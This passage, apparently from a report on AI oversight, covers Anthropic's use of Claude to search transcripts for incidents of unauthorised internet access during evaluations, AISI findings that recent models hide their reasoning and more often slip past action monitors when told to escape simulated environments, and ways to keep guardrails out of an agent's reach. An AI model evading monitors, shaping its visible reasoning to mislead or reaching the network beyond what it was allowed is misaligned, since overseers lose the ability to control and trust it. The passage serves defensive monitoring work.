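Anthropic's search for further incidents also lacked full independence, because it used Claude to assess Claude. An initial search missed some of the relevant transcripts. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. Its first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and depended little on Claude's judgement. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, but any blind spot shared by the reviewing and reviewed models could have affected this result.

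Using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is now typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor reads the agent's actions and often the reasoning text in which it plans them. The agent writes that text, so the sensor depends on the equipment under control for part of its input. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests that told them to escape weak simulated environments, recent models also got past a monitor of their actions more often. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that monitors rely on are weakening faster than the institute expected.

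A monitor's measured miss rate can therefore rise when the developer releases a new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, which makes it hard to know how much margin to leave.

Developers can make a guardrail less dependent on the agent by keeping it out of the agent's reach. The guardrail can run under a separate account that the agent has no permission to change, and store its records where the agent can't edit them. It can also check commands where they take effect, rather than relying on the agent's description of them. After the cases it reported in October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Disconnecting the network doesn't require working out what the agent is trying to do, but it rules out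 any test that needs the real internet, and somebody still has to check that the connection is off.
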